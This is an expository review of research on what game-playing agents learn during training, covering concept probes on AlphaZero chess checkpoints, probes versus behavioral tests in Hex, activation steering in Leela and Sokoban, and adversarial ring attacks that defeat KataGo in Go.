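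The positions come from 100,000 games in ChessBase, a database of human chess. After removing duplicates, the researchers sampled 100,000 positions to fit the probes, 30,000 to choose their settings and 30,000 to test them. For yes-or-no concepts, they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Some concepts are rare, so the smallest training set had 50,363 positions.

For a concept with continuous values, the probe is a weighted sum of one layer's activations:

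prediction = w₁ × activation 1 + w₂ × activation 2 + … + w₁₆₃₈₄ × activation 16,384 + b

The researchers chose the weights and the constant b to minimize

average of (prediction − concept value)² + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the weights and b)

The second term, scaled by λ, penalizes every nonzero weight, so the probe uses only a small share of the activations. The penalty keeps the probe simple, so that a good prediction reflects structure in the network rather than computation in the probe. For yes-or-no concepts, a further function turns the sum into a probability.

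The score for a continuous concept, calculated on the test positions, is

r² = 1 − sum of (true value − prediction)² / sum of (true value − average value)²

A perfect probe has an r² of 1, and a probe that always predicts the average has an r² of 0. If the true values in three positions are −2, 0 and 2 and the probe predicts −1, 0 and 1, then r² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is twice the accuracy minus 1, so random guessing also scores 0.

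The researchers fitted a separate probe for every combination of concept, layer and checkpoint, about 4,200 probes per checkpoint. They call the resulting graphs "what-when-where plots" because each shows the training step and layer at which one concept becomes readable. The plots add network depth as a third dimension to the probe-by-checkpoint table.

Every concept is a function of the position, so the input already contains all the information. A rising score therefore means that the network has rearranged this information so that a weighted sum can extract it. As a control, the researchers fitted probes directly to the input. To check that the probes don't find spurious patterns, they also fitted probes to random numbers in place of the concept values, and these scored zero everywhere. As in Capture the Flag, the untrained network provides another baseline. Its random parameters turn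 the 7,616 input numbers into more than twice as many activations, which gives a probe more features to combine.

### What became readable, and when

For many concepts, probe scores stay low in every layer until about 32,000 training steps, or 3% of the run, and then rise quickly. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* describes a common pattern in which the score increases with depth up to about the tenth layer and then stays level. Stockfish's total score, which combines all the other terms, is a good example. Its r² began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps, exceeded 0.75 in the tenth layer by 64,000 steps and leveled off at around 128,000 steps.

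The increase with depth comes partly from the network's design. Each layer combines information only from neighboring squares, so the network needs several layers to work out that a bishop in one corner attacks a piece in the opposite one. But the score for one concept, whether the opponent could give checkmate if it were their turn, keeps rising throughout the network. The researchers conclude that the network itself looks at least one move ahead, although AlphaZero has a separate search for that purpose.

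Some scores fall again, which is harder to interpret. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score becomes harder to read from the later layers. The network may use the information in earlier layers and then discard it, or store it in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. The researchers suggest that AlphaZero evaluates material differently from Stockfish, whose score depends on where the pieces stand as well as how many there are. In support of this, a simpler measure, the difference in piece values between the two sides, becomes easier to read with depth in the trained network. AlphaZero therefore seems to keep track of material but judge it differently from Stockfish. A falling score for a human concept could be an early sign of play that the concept doesn't describe.

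A few concepts were never readable, most of them about pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same color as one's own bishop. AlphaZero may not compute these concepts, or a probe limited to a few activations may fail to collect the information because there are usually more pawns on the board than any other kind of piece.

The researchers repeated the probing on a second training run with different initial random parameters, and the concepts developed in much the same way. The timing still depends on the training settings. For example, they expect that the period of rapid change would shift if the program updated the networks that generate its self-play games more or less often than every 1,000 steps.

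### Which concepts predict the value estimate

The probes predict concepts from activations. The researchers also worked in the opposite direction and tried to predict AlphaZero's value estimate from the concepts:

predicted value = tanh(w₁ × concept 1 + w₂ × concept 2 + … + b)

The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. They fitted this formula separately at each checkpoint, so the changing weights show how the relationship between the concepts and the estimate developed.

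The first regression used only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 steps, its weights approached the conventional values, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns. The second regression used six of Stockfish's terms, rescaled so that their weights could be compared. Material became important first, at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000 steps onward, when probes were also beginning to detect many concepts. Space became important later and had little weight.

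This order makes sense because a player who doesn't know that a queen is worth more than a pawn gains little from subtler considerations. But these weights are correlations too. Players with more pieces also tend to attack more squares, so the weight on one term can include some of the influence of another.

### Openings compared with five centuries of human play

The researchers tracked the network's behavior by recording the probabilities its policy assigned to moves in standard opening positions. For the first 25,000 training steps, the policy gave all moves about the same probability. Recognizable opening theory developed between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps, roughly when many concepts became readable. After White opens with e4, Black has 20 possible replies. The combined probability of the four that are particularly common among human players (c5, c6, e5 and e6) rose from 20%, the share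 expected by chance, to 80%.

In the same period, the network quickly learned that d4, a pawn move, and Nf3, a knight move, were both reasonable after e4 e5. It then dropped d4 almost as quickly and settled on Nf3.

The researchers compared the development of AlphaZero's first move with that of human players, using games from 1475 onward. They measured variety by entropy:

entropy = −sum over all moves of (probability × log₂ probability)

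The entropy is 4.32 bits if all 20 first moves are equally likely and 0 if one move is certain. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally likely moves, which is easier to picture.

| | Entropy of the first move | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 bits | 1.3 |
| Top-level human games, end of the 20th century | 1.87 bits | 3.7 |
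| AlphaZero, untrained | 4.32 bits | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million steps, three runs | 2.76 to 3.02 bits | 6.8 to 8.1 |

Human players started with e4 and gradually added alternatives, while AlphaZero started with every opening move and narrowed its choices. These opposite trends are clearer than the remaining difference between human and AlphaZero play. The earliest period of human play has only 135 recorded games, and AlphaZero's training games include deliberate randomness, so poor moves always keep some probability.

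The runs also differed from one another. In the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which White brings out a bishop to attack a knight, Black's main replies are a6, which attacks the bishop with a pawn, and the Berlin Defense, which brings out the other knight. Two of four training runs came to prefer the Berlin Defense, with probabilities of 89% and 93%, and the other two preferred a6, with 86% and 89%. The replies are about equally good, so the choice would hardly affect a run's rating. Two runs can therefore develop similar concepts and still adopt different lines of play, and someone who studied only one run might mistake an accident of that run for a stage that every run goes through.

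### Kramnik's comparison of checkpoints

Kramnik examined 100 randomly chosen games from each of three matches between checkpoints before seeing the other results, so they could not have influenced what he noticed. He then chose ten tactical openings, which lead to sharp exchanges, and ten positional ones, which lead to quieter play. For two of the matches, the checkpoints played 1,000 games from each group of openings.

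| Match | Kramnik's account of the difference | Elo lead of the later checkpoint, tactical openings | Elo lead, positional openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 vs. 32,000 steps | The earlier checkpoint misjudges material in complex positions and loses it in exchanges | Not played | Not played |
| 32,000 vs. 64,000 steps | The later checkpoint understands king safety better when material is unequal | 365 | 343 |
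| 64,000 vs. 128,000 steps | The later checkpoint judges better which attacks will succeed, and can accept a sacrifice and defend | 152 | 123 |

His account matches the value estimates well, because both show the network learning material first and king safety later. The agreement is valuable because the two methods are very different. He judged complete games that included search, while the formula used only the network's output on human positions. He also noted that the 64,000-step checkpoint seemed somewhat stronger in every respect, which a list of separate concepts would not convey.

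Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero acquires tactical skills before positional ones. The Elo leads are weaker support for this. If tactical skill had developed first, positional skill should have been catching up by the later match, but the lead was larger in the tactical openings in both matches, by 22 points and then by 29. Quiet openings also end in more draws, 58% against 34% in the later match, and draws reduce the stronger player's score regardless of its skills. The researchers call the result circumstantial and say there are other explanations.

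### Fixed positions and correlations

The researchers used the same positions from human games at every checkpoint. As with the scripted opponents in Capture the Flag, keeping them fixed means any difference between checkpoints must come from the network.

The disadvantage is that the set leaves out positions that only AlphaZero reaches. Sacrifices that human players almost never make will hardly appear in it, so the probes measure how the network represents chess as humans play it. The opposite problem may arise early in training, when the network has learned only from nearly random games and human positions are unfamiliar to it. Researchers could reduce both problems by pooling positions from AlphaZero's games at different stages of training into a second fixed set, much as Jaderberg and colleagues pooled clips of Capture the Flag, and fitting the probes separately on each set.

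A high score also doesn't show that the network uses the concept, or even that it represents the concept rather than something that usually accompanies it. The researchers acknowledge this and explain why it is difficult to test by changing the position. Suppose a queen is shielding its king from an enemy rook that can capture the queen. Moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check, so one cannot change whether the queen is threatened without also changing whether the king is in check. The study of AlphaZero in Hex used behavioral tests to address this problem.

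Low scores are ambiguous for other reasons. Stockfish's threats term combines the existence of threats with a judgment of how serious they are, so a low score could mean that the network doesn't represent the threats or that it represents their seriousness differently. Looking at a probe's worst errors can help in such cases. The researchers examined the positions with the most extreme errors for the probe of Stockfish's total score in the tenth layer of the final network. In 12 of these positions, the probe favored White more than Stockfish did, and in all 12, White could capture Black's queen.

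These errors point to a real difference between the programs. Stockfish searches further when pieces are being exchanged, so its evaluation does not need to anticipate the capture, but AlphaZero's network benefits from anticipating it. Nobody had listed this difference as a concept, and the consistent pattern in the probes' errors revealed it. The researchers inspected errors for only one concept, layer and checkpoint, but doing the same at successive checkpoints could show when a new kind of disagreement with human evaluation appears.

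### Matrix factorization

The researchers also looked for structure in the activations without using their list of concepts. They applied non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of non-negative numbers as the product of two smaller ones. Each square of the board has 256 activations in a layer. The method finds 36 common patterns of activation, called factors, and describes each square by how strongly each factor contributes to it:

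activations (squares × 256) ≈ weights (squares × 36) × factors (36 × 256)

All the numbers in the smaller tables must be zero or positive, so the factors can add up but not cancel each other. The researchers fitted them on 10,000 positions, then shaded the board according to each factor's weights and looked for a pattern.

Some factors were easy to recognize. One in the first layer marks squares that a diagonally moving piece can reach, but only up to three squares away, which fits with information spreading gradually through the layers. Another, in the third layer, counts how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square. But most factors in the later layers remain unexplained, and these layers are the most likely to contain ideas beyond basic rules of movement.

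The method has another drawback for tracking change. The researchers applied it only to the fully trained network, so the results don't show when any factor developed. Fitting new factors at each checkpoint would produce 36 patterns each time in no fixed order, and someone would have to match them across checkpoints before comparing them.

### Extracting concepts that have no name

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find concepts that AlphaZero has and human players lack. They began with two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, and kept only the positions from its games where the two preferred different moves. This step needs no list of concepts and selects positions where behavior changed late in training.

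At each such position, AlphaZero's search examines many possible continuations. The researchers compared the one it preferred with others it had judged clearly worse, and looked for a vector v, a list of one number per activation, that satisfies

v · (activations in the preferred line) ≥ v · (activations in the worse line)

at every step of the two lines. The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Among the vectors that meet all the conditions, they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, so that as few activations as possible are involved. A vector of zeros satisfies the inequality as written, so a working version needs a further condition, such as a minimum difference. The idea is that if AlphaZero prefers one plan to another for a reason, the reason should be more strongly present in the activations along that plan. For plans whose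 purpose is to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

Schut and colleagues first tested the method on concepts that people had already labeled. On new positions, the inequalities held 92% of the time for a set of strategic themes and 76% for Stockfish's terms. They then shifted the network's activations slightly toward the vector for a theme, and AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme. This is stronger evidence that AlphaZero uses the concept than a probe provides, because changing the activations changed its moves.

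Two filters followed. The first kept only concepts that could be taught to an earlier checkpoint. For each concept, the researchers collected example positions and chose as the student the latest checkpoint that preferred the same move as the final network in fewer than 20% of them. They trained the student to imitate the final network's move probabilities on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained on these examples improved more than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

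The other filter tested novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed its vector more accurately than those from human games, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. The human positions also passed through AlphaZero's network, so the filter shows only that a pattern is less typical of human games as AlphaZero represents them, and players may still know the idea.

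### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

In the 2023 preprint, four grandmasters, including Kramnik and Dommaraju Gukesh, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Each grandmaster saw three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

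| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles per phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

Together, the four grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 52 after. All four improved, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Unlike the experiments with student networks, this one had no comparison group that studied ordinary puzzles or AlphaZero's moves in random positions. A player who learned only that AlphaZero tends to prefer quiet moves to immediate attacks could have improved without grasping any particular concept. In the journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) write that the results "suggest" an improvement, where the preprint had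 "show."

In one example, White's strongest pieces are lined up against the enemy king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board, the only way to keep its advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the underlying concept roughly as dynamic maneuvers that span the whole board, and add that such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them. A grandmaster called one of AlphaZero's ideas in a different puzzle "not natural."

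A concept of this kind could be a row in a probe suite even without a name. Its vector applies only to the activations of the network it came from, but any checkpoint can play its example positions. Schut and colleagues used such positions to measure how fast their students had learned. They found the point in self-play training when AlphaZero first agreed with the final network as often as the student did, and concluded that 50 epochs of teaching could replace between 10,000 and 100,000 epochs of self-play. Repeating this comparison for every concept and checkpoint would show when each concept took hold. But because the final network supplies both the concepts and the right answers, the suite would miss a line like d4 after e4 and e5, which AlphaZero adopted early and soon abandoned.

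## AlphaZero in Hex: concept probes compared with behavioral tests

The chess probes showed when concepts such as king safety could be read from AlphaZero's network, but not whether the network used them to choose moves. Lovering and colleagues (NeurIPS 2022) ran both concept probes and behavioral tests on 21 checkpoints of a Hex agent, so they could compare when the agent began to act on each concept with when its network began to encode it.

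### The game and its concepts

The Hex board is a diamond of hexagonal cells. Black tries to connect the top edge to the bottom, and White tries to connect the left edge to the right. Pieces never move. On a full board, exactly one player has connected their edges, so there are no draws, and a player can block the opponent for good only by completing their own connection.

Players therefore look for connections that the opponent cannot break even by moving first. The basic case is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. *Optimal Play in Hex on Finite and Infinite Boards* (2026), a mathematical study, calls such a link a virtual connection and describes longer ones as compositions of bridges.

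Lovering and colleagues chose nine concepts, including connection patterns of this kind, which Hex players call templates, and two kinds of cell that are not worth playing in. A dead cell is an empty cell that cannot affect who wins, whichever player fills it. Captured cells are empty cells that one player effectively owns already, because if the opponent plays in one, the owner can reply in another and leave the opponent's piece dead.

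The agents came from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, which trained them with AlphaZero's method and a search of 64 positions. Their Elo ratings rose smoothly, so the rating curve doesn't indicate when an agent learned any of the nine concepts.

### A board that the bridge decides

A behavioral test needs a position in which the concept determines the result. A small invented board shows how to build one for the bridge, where B is a black piece, W is a white piece, and x and y are the bridge's two empty cells.

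```
 . . B .
  W x y W
   . B . .
    . B . .
```

Black has a chain from the bottom edge to the third row and a piece on the top edge, and the bridge joins them. White has a piece at each end of the second row and needs both x and y to complete the row.

The tester now makes White play x, and the agent moves for Black. If it plays y, it completes its chain and wins. If it plays anywhere else, White plays y and wins. No other move can win or delay the loss, so the tester can score the agent's move as right or wrong without judging the quality of its play.

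The designer has to place White's pieces as carefully as Black's. Without the white piece on the right, White would need another move after taking y, and Black might find a way around. A wrong reply would then not necessarily lose, so the final result would be weaker evidence about the bridge. Each template needs its own arrangement, since a longer connection has more cells where the opponent can intrude, and each intrusion has a different correct reply.

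In the tests for dead and captured cells, the agent passes by playing elsewhere. Lovering and colleagues found that even the fully trained agent made pointless moves in about a quarter of these tests. It may not have fully learned the concepts, or it may have had no reason to avoid such moves, because training rewards winning but not winning quickly. If Black can still win after wasting a move, playing in a dead cell carries no penalty. The move is a mistake only on boards where it changes the result. The share of empty cells that are dead or captured also matters for interpreting the failure rate, because a player who moves at random would choose them at that rate.

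### A control for the probes

The probes face a different problem, since a classifier may learn to recognize a bridge by itself. The scrambled boards, all rearranged in the same way, measure how far this goes. A board that contained a bridge keeps its label, and its two pieces and two empty cells are still there, but they no longer touch. The classifier can still learn which combinations of cells go with the label, while the network cannot apply anything it has learned about neighboring cells. If each board had its own rearrangement, almost nothing would connect the cells to the label, the classifier would do little better than guessing, and the control would be too easy to beat. The score that remains is the selectivity:

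selectivity = accuracy on real boards − accuracy on scrambled boards

A probe that is right on 90% of real boards and 70% of scrambled ones has a selectivity of 20 points, although 90% alone might look like strong evidence.

The control is well suited to these agents because their networks are fully connected. Every input feeds every unit of the next layer, so nothing in the design marks two cells as neighbors. With random parameters, the network should treat real and scrambled boards alike, and selectivity should start near zero. Any selectivity at later checkpoints comes from training. The chess network, by contrast, had part of the board's geometry built into its layers.

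Using the probes, Lovering and colleagues also found that the final layers best encode concepts for short-term planning near the end of the game, while the middle layers best encode concepts for long-term planning. This may be because the final layers have to produce the next move, and a threatened bridge determines that move directly.

### Use before encoding

Behavioral test results improved about halfway through training, before probe results did. Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovers a concept before the network learns to encode it.

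This fits AlphaZero's training, in which the network learns to imitate the moves the search favored. In the invented board, the reply at y wins immediately, so a search that tries it will find the win even if the network has no representation of bridges. After many such games, the network should begin to prefer y without the search, and it might develop a representation of bridges because that helps predict such replies.

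The search follows the same rules at every checkpoint and only the network's parameters change, so the halfway improvement must come from something the network learned. With 50 empty cells, a search of 64 positions can look at each reply about once and follow very few of them further. Which ones it follows depends on the network's move probabilities and its estimates of who is winning. The network may have learned to judge positions well enough to guide the search, without yet encoding the concept in a form that a linear classifier can read. Running the same boards with the search turned off would show how much of the improvement depends on the search.

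The order also depends on how the researchers dated each improvement. Their threshold for the first improvement was 5%, which is low for tests with 100 boards. If an agent passes about half of a random sample of 100 boards, the standard error of its score is 5 points, as large as the threshold. Using the same boards at every checkpoint removes part of this noise, but a score that fluctuates more is still likely to cross a low threshold earlier by chance.

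The two scores also rise by different amounts, so using the same threshold for both can misrepresent which came first. Suppose the pass rate rises from 20% to 100% and selectivity rises from 0 to 25 points, and both complete the same fraction of their rise at every checkpoint. The pass rate gains 5 points after about 6% of its rise, but selectivity gains 5 points only after 20%. A 5-point threshold would therefore make the behavior seem to come first, even though the two scores rose together. Comparing the checkpoints at which each score completes half of its own rise would avoid this problem.

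"Halfway" also needs care, because *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* saved its checkpoints on a schedule "exponential in compute," so each interval takes more computation than the one before. If every checkpoint required 1.5 times as much total compute as the previous one, the eleventh of 21 would come after less than 2% of the run, and the last interval would take up a third of it. This spacing cannot reverse the order of two events, but it can make the gap between them look longer or shorter, and two changes within a single interval would look simultaneous.

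The concept probes and the behavioral tests both use boards that people constructed. The agent may rarely meet such positions in its own games, particularly late in training, when its opponent no longer allows simple threats. A network could encode bridges well in the positions it usually sees and less clearly on constructed boards. This might delay detection by the probes more than by the tests, because search can partly make up for unfamiliar positions by trying moves, while the probes use only the activations.

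There is therefore good evidence that the agent's behavior on these tests changed around the middle of the checkpoint series, but weaker evidence that it changed before the concepts were encoded. The study also did not alter the activations to see whether the agent's moves would change, so it cannot show that the agent used the information the probes detected at later checkpoints.

### What each disagreement can mean

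The two instruments can agree or disagree in four ways.

| | Agent fails the test | Agent passes the test |
|---|---|---|
| **Low probe score** | The agent probably has not learned the concept | The search or a cruder rule finds the move, or the network stores the concept in a form the probe cannot read |
| **High probe score** | The network does not use the information, something else overrides it, or the move does not matter on that board | The agent may use the concept, but the probe may also be reading something that merely accompanies it |

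The Hex agent was in the upper right cell for part of its training. A chess network is an unusually clear example of the lower left cell. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied Leela Chess Zero, an engine trained much like AlphaZero. They passed each intermediate layer's activations through the network's final output stage, which shows the move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer favored the winning move, but the final output was a different move.

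The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. In 87.3% of them, the solution involved giving up material, and the network usually replaced it with a quiet move. To test whether a learned preference for safe play was responsible, they shifted the activations in one of the last layers so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change solved 519 more but lost 129 that the network had solved before, so the preference for safety is often useful.

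Sandmann and colleagues also ran the search that Leela uses in training on the forgotten puzzles, and the correct move received the most visits in 99.4% of them. An agent using this search would therefore pass a behavioral test that its network alone fails, which resembles the Hex result. But Leela is a finished network, and the researchers think that such positions most likely never occurred in its training. A search can thus outperform its network either because the network is at a stage of learning where it has not yet caught up, or because the position is too rare for it ever to do so.

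### Changing the activations

Later studies have changed the activations of agents for other games and observed how their moves changed. In Hex, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) examined a network's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the board contributes to the processing of another. In one example on a 19×19 board, the attention pattern matched virtual connections. This suggests that the network follows these connections, but the match is no better evidence that the network uses them than a successful probe would be.

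Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, went further with Leela, which they also studied without its search. They took puzzles that the network solves, made a slightly altered copy of each position, and replaced the network's activations on one square with those from the altered copy. The effect was unusually large for the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. Replacing that square's activations in one of the later layers reduced the probability of the correct first move by an amount equivalent to a drop from 50% to 13%. The network therefore depends on information about a future move, at least in difficult puzzles.

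The most convincing test of concepts first found with probes comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can get permanently stuck, so planning ahead helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that has no separate search and no explicit model of the game. They suspected that it represents its plan square by square, and defined two concepts for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either concept can also have the value "never."

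Linear probes decoded both concepts far more accurately from the agent's activations than from the board. Each probe has a vector for each possible answer, and the researchers added these vectors to the activations to try to change the agent's plan. They built levels with a short and a long route to the same goal, where the agent normally takes the short one. They added the vector for "never" on the squares of the short route and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with random vectors of similar size.

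| Vectors added | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, from trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, from trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often for the agent's route, and their results varied widely. Perhaps almost any disturbance along the short route can sometimes push the agent onto the other one. The trained vectors were much more reliable and produced a specific route that the agent would not otherwise have chosen. This is strong evidence that the agent uses the information the probes detect.

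A concept can also influence many moves without mattering much for winning. *Prism* (2026) describes a Go agent that assigns each position to one of a set of learned concepts and uses that concept to choose its move. Replacing the assigned concept changed the move in 69.4% of cases, as expected when every decision depends on the concept. The researchers then replaced the agent's moves under one concept at a time with random ones. This reduced the agent's win rate against the program GNU Go by only 9.4 percentage points for the most common concept, active in 33.0% of positions, but by 48.2 points for another, active in 15.4%. A suite that selected concepts by frequency could therefore leave out the one that matters most for winning.

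Bush and colleagues also saved a checkpoint every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. At each checkpoint, they measured how well probes could read the concepts and how many additional levels, out of 1,000, the agent solved if it had to stand still for five steps first, which gave it more time to compute. Both measures rose together, and the agent benefited reliably from the extra time only once its representations were well developed.

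This differs from the order in Hex, which makes sense because the Hex agent can use its search to find a move that its network does not yet favor. The Sokoban agent has only its network, so the ability to plan has to develop there. The correlation alone doesn't establish that one caused the other, since many abilities improve over the same 50 million steps. The route experiments provide causal evidence, but only for the trained agent. Repeating them at each checkpoint, with vectors from that checkpoint's own probes, would show when the agent's plans began to determine its moves.

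## Go programs: weaknesses found by a trained opponent

The chess and Hex tests depended on concepts that people could name in advance, such as king safety or the bridge. One way to avoid this is to group unlabeled stretches of play, as in Capture the Flag. Another is to train a new agent only to beat the one under study, and then look at how it wins. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with KataGo, an open-source Go program, and found a weakness that its ratings and years of use by professional players had not revealed.

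### Errors people already knew about

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, usually of 19×19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying all of its liberties, the empty points next to it.

The ladder is one of the first tactics beginners learn. The defender has only one move that might save a threatened group, and the attacker has only one that keeps up the threat. Each exchange repeats the same pattern one step along the diagonal, until the group reaches the edge of the board and dies or reaches a friendly stone and escapes. The outcome can depend on a stone dozens of moves away, and Go programs often misjudge it, especially early in training. *ELF OpenGo*, a program built on AlphaZero's method, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, but *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone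 Based Solvers* (2025) notes that it often mishandled ladders.

A ladder test is easy to write because Go players know the pattern and the right answer. KataGo would pass it with little learning, because a hand-written module works out the ladders and gives the result to the network.

### Training against a frozen copy

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does, and its developers publish its checkpoints. The researchers attacked checkpoint 505, from June 2022, which they estimate plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human when it searches more than about 128 positions per move.

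The new opponent starts with random parameters and plays against a frozen copy of KataGo. Training uses only the opponent's own moves, so the opponent learns to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. The opponent searches 600 positions per move. Its search takes KataGo's replies from KataGo's own network, whereas search in ordinary self-play models the other side as playing like the searcher. The researchers therefore had to be able to run KataGo's network on any position, but they did not need to see its parameters.

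An opponent that started out playing randomly would lose every game to a strong program and learn little about winning. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their opponent against an early KataGo checkpoint first and switched to a later one whenever the opponent won more than half its games. Once the opponent could beat checkpoint 505, they gradually increased how much KataGo could search.

Their first opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by exploiting the scoring rules. A game ends when both players pass, and under the rules KataGo had trained on, a player's territory doesn't count if enemy stones remain in it. KataGo passed while such stones were still on the board, and the opponent then passed too and won. After its last move, KataGo's network typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99.5%. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing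 early, the opponent lost every game. They then trained another opponent against the modified program, and it found a more serious weakness.

### The ring

The second opponent places a small group of stones that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a closed ring, which Wang and colleagues call a cyclic group. The opponent then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could usually save the ring with a simple move, such as capturing the small group inside. But its network predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

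| Positions KataGo searched per move | Opponent's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (network alone) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helps, but searching 10 million positions takes over an hour per move even on expensive home hardware. The researchers also took five games KataGo had lost, went back to the last point where it could still have won, and let it search a billion positions, but it chose a losing move in all five.

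The opponent is a poor Go player. A novice on the team beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and in more than 2,300 games on a public server it earned a rank of about 17 kyu, which is beginner level. KataGo beats professionals, yet it loses to an opponent that beginners can beat. A rating calculated only from the match at 4,096 positions would put the opponent about 620 Elo points above KataGo.

There was no reason to expect KataGo's rating to reflect the problem, because rings are rare in normal play and a copy of KataGo that misjudges them will seldom build or attack one.

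### Earlier checkpoints and other programs

Because the old networks were available, Wang and colleagues could replay the finished opponent against them. The attack worked well against checkpoint 127 without search. That network had trained on 1.2 billion samples, compared with 2.9 billion for checkpoint 505, so the weakness had been present for more than half of KataGo's training. It was still there in December 2022, when the last network before the repair lost all 50 games while searching 200 positions per move.

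The opponent did poorly against checkpoint 39, a much smaller network from early in training, but a Go expert on the team doubted that the weakness developed between checkpoints 39 and 127. The expert studied games from an earlier stage of the opponent's training, when it was already trapping large groups, though mostly not rings. Checkpoint 39 did not seem to recognize the trap. It made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group.

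Other programs share the weakness. The opponent had trained only against KataGo, and its search assumed it was playing KataGo, but it won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best humans almost never beat these programs. The team's expert then learned the attack from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo-based program online. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other people have since used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt.

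David Wu, KataGo's creator, has suggested that the network counts the same liberties several times because information travels around the ring and the network does not detect when that information has returned to its starting point. KataGo's network is convolutional, meaning that its layers mostly combine information from neighboring points. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. An opponent adapted to it won 78% of games, even when the program searched 65,536 positions per move. The convolutional design is thus an unlikely cause, and Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that evaluate groups the same way.

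The transformer also seemed to mishandle the "flying dagger," a complicated opening pattern, when a professional played it, according to the game notes on *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website. KataGo once had the same weakness, which its developers fixed with hand-made training positions that the transformer had not trained on.

### The repair, and what happened to the probe

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of self-play games began in positions where the ring attack was under way. He chose the positions by hand and added contrasting versions in which the same group had more or fewer liberties. By May 2023, the original opponent won only 5.9% of games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 games when KataGo searched 1,600 positions.

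Replaying this opponent against each new checkpoint is a fixed probe, and its result suggests that KataGo had learned to handle rings. But when Wang and colleagues trained the opponent further against the repaired network, it won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move, still using a ring but along the side of the board instead of in the corner. Tseng and colleagues did the same with later networks. In the table, all win rates for the newly adapted opponents are at 4,096 positions per move.

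| KataGo network | Win rate of an opponent trained earlier | Win rate of a newly adapted opponent |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the repair | – | 97% |
| May 2023 | 0% (at 1,600 positions) | 47% |
| December 2023 | 0% (the original opponent) | 65% |
| May 2024 | 3% (at 4,096 positions) | 75% |

KataGo's developers added positions from the December opponent to the training data between the last two rows. That opponent's win rate dropped from 65% to 3%, but a new opponent that made a larger, oblong ring won 75% of its games after only 293 days of further training on a single V100 graphics processor.

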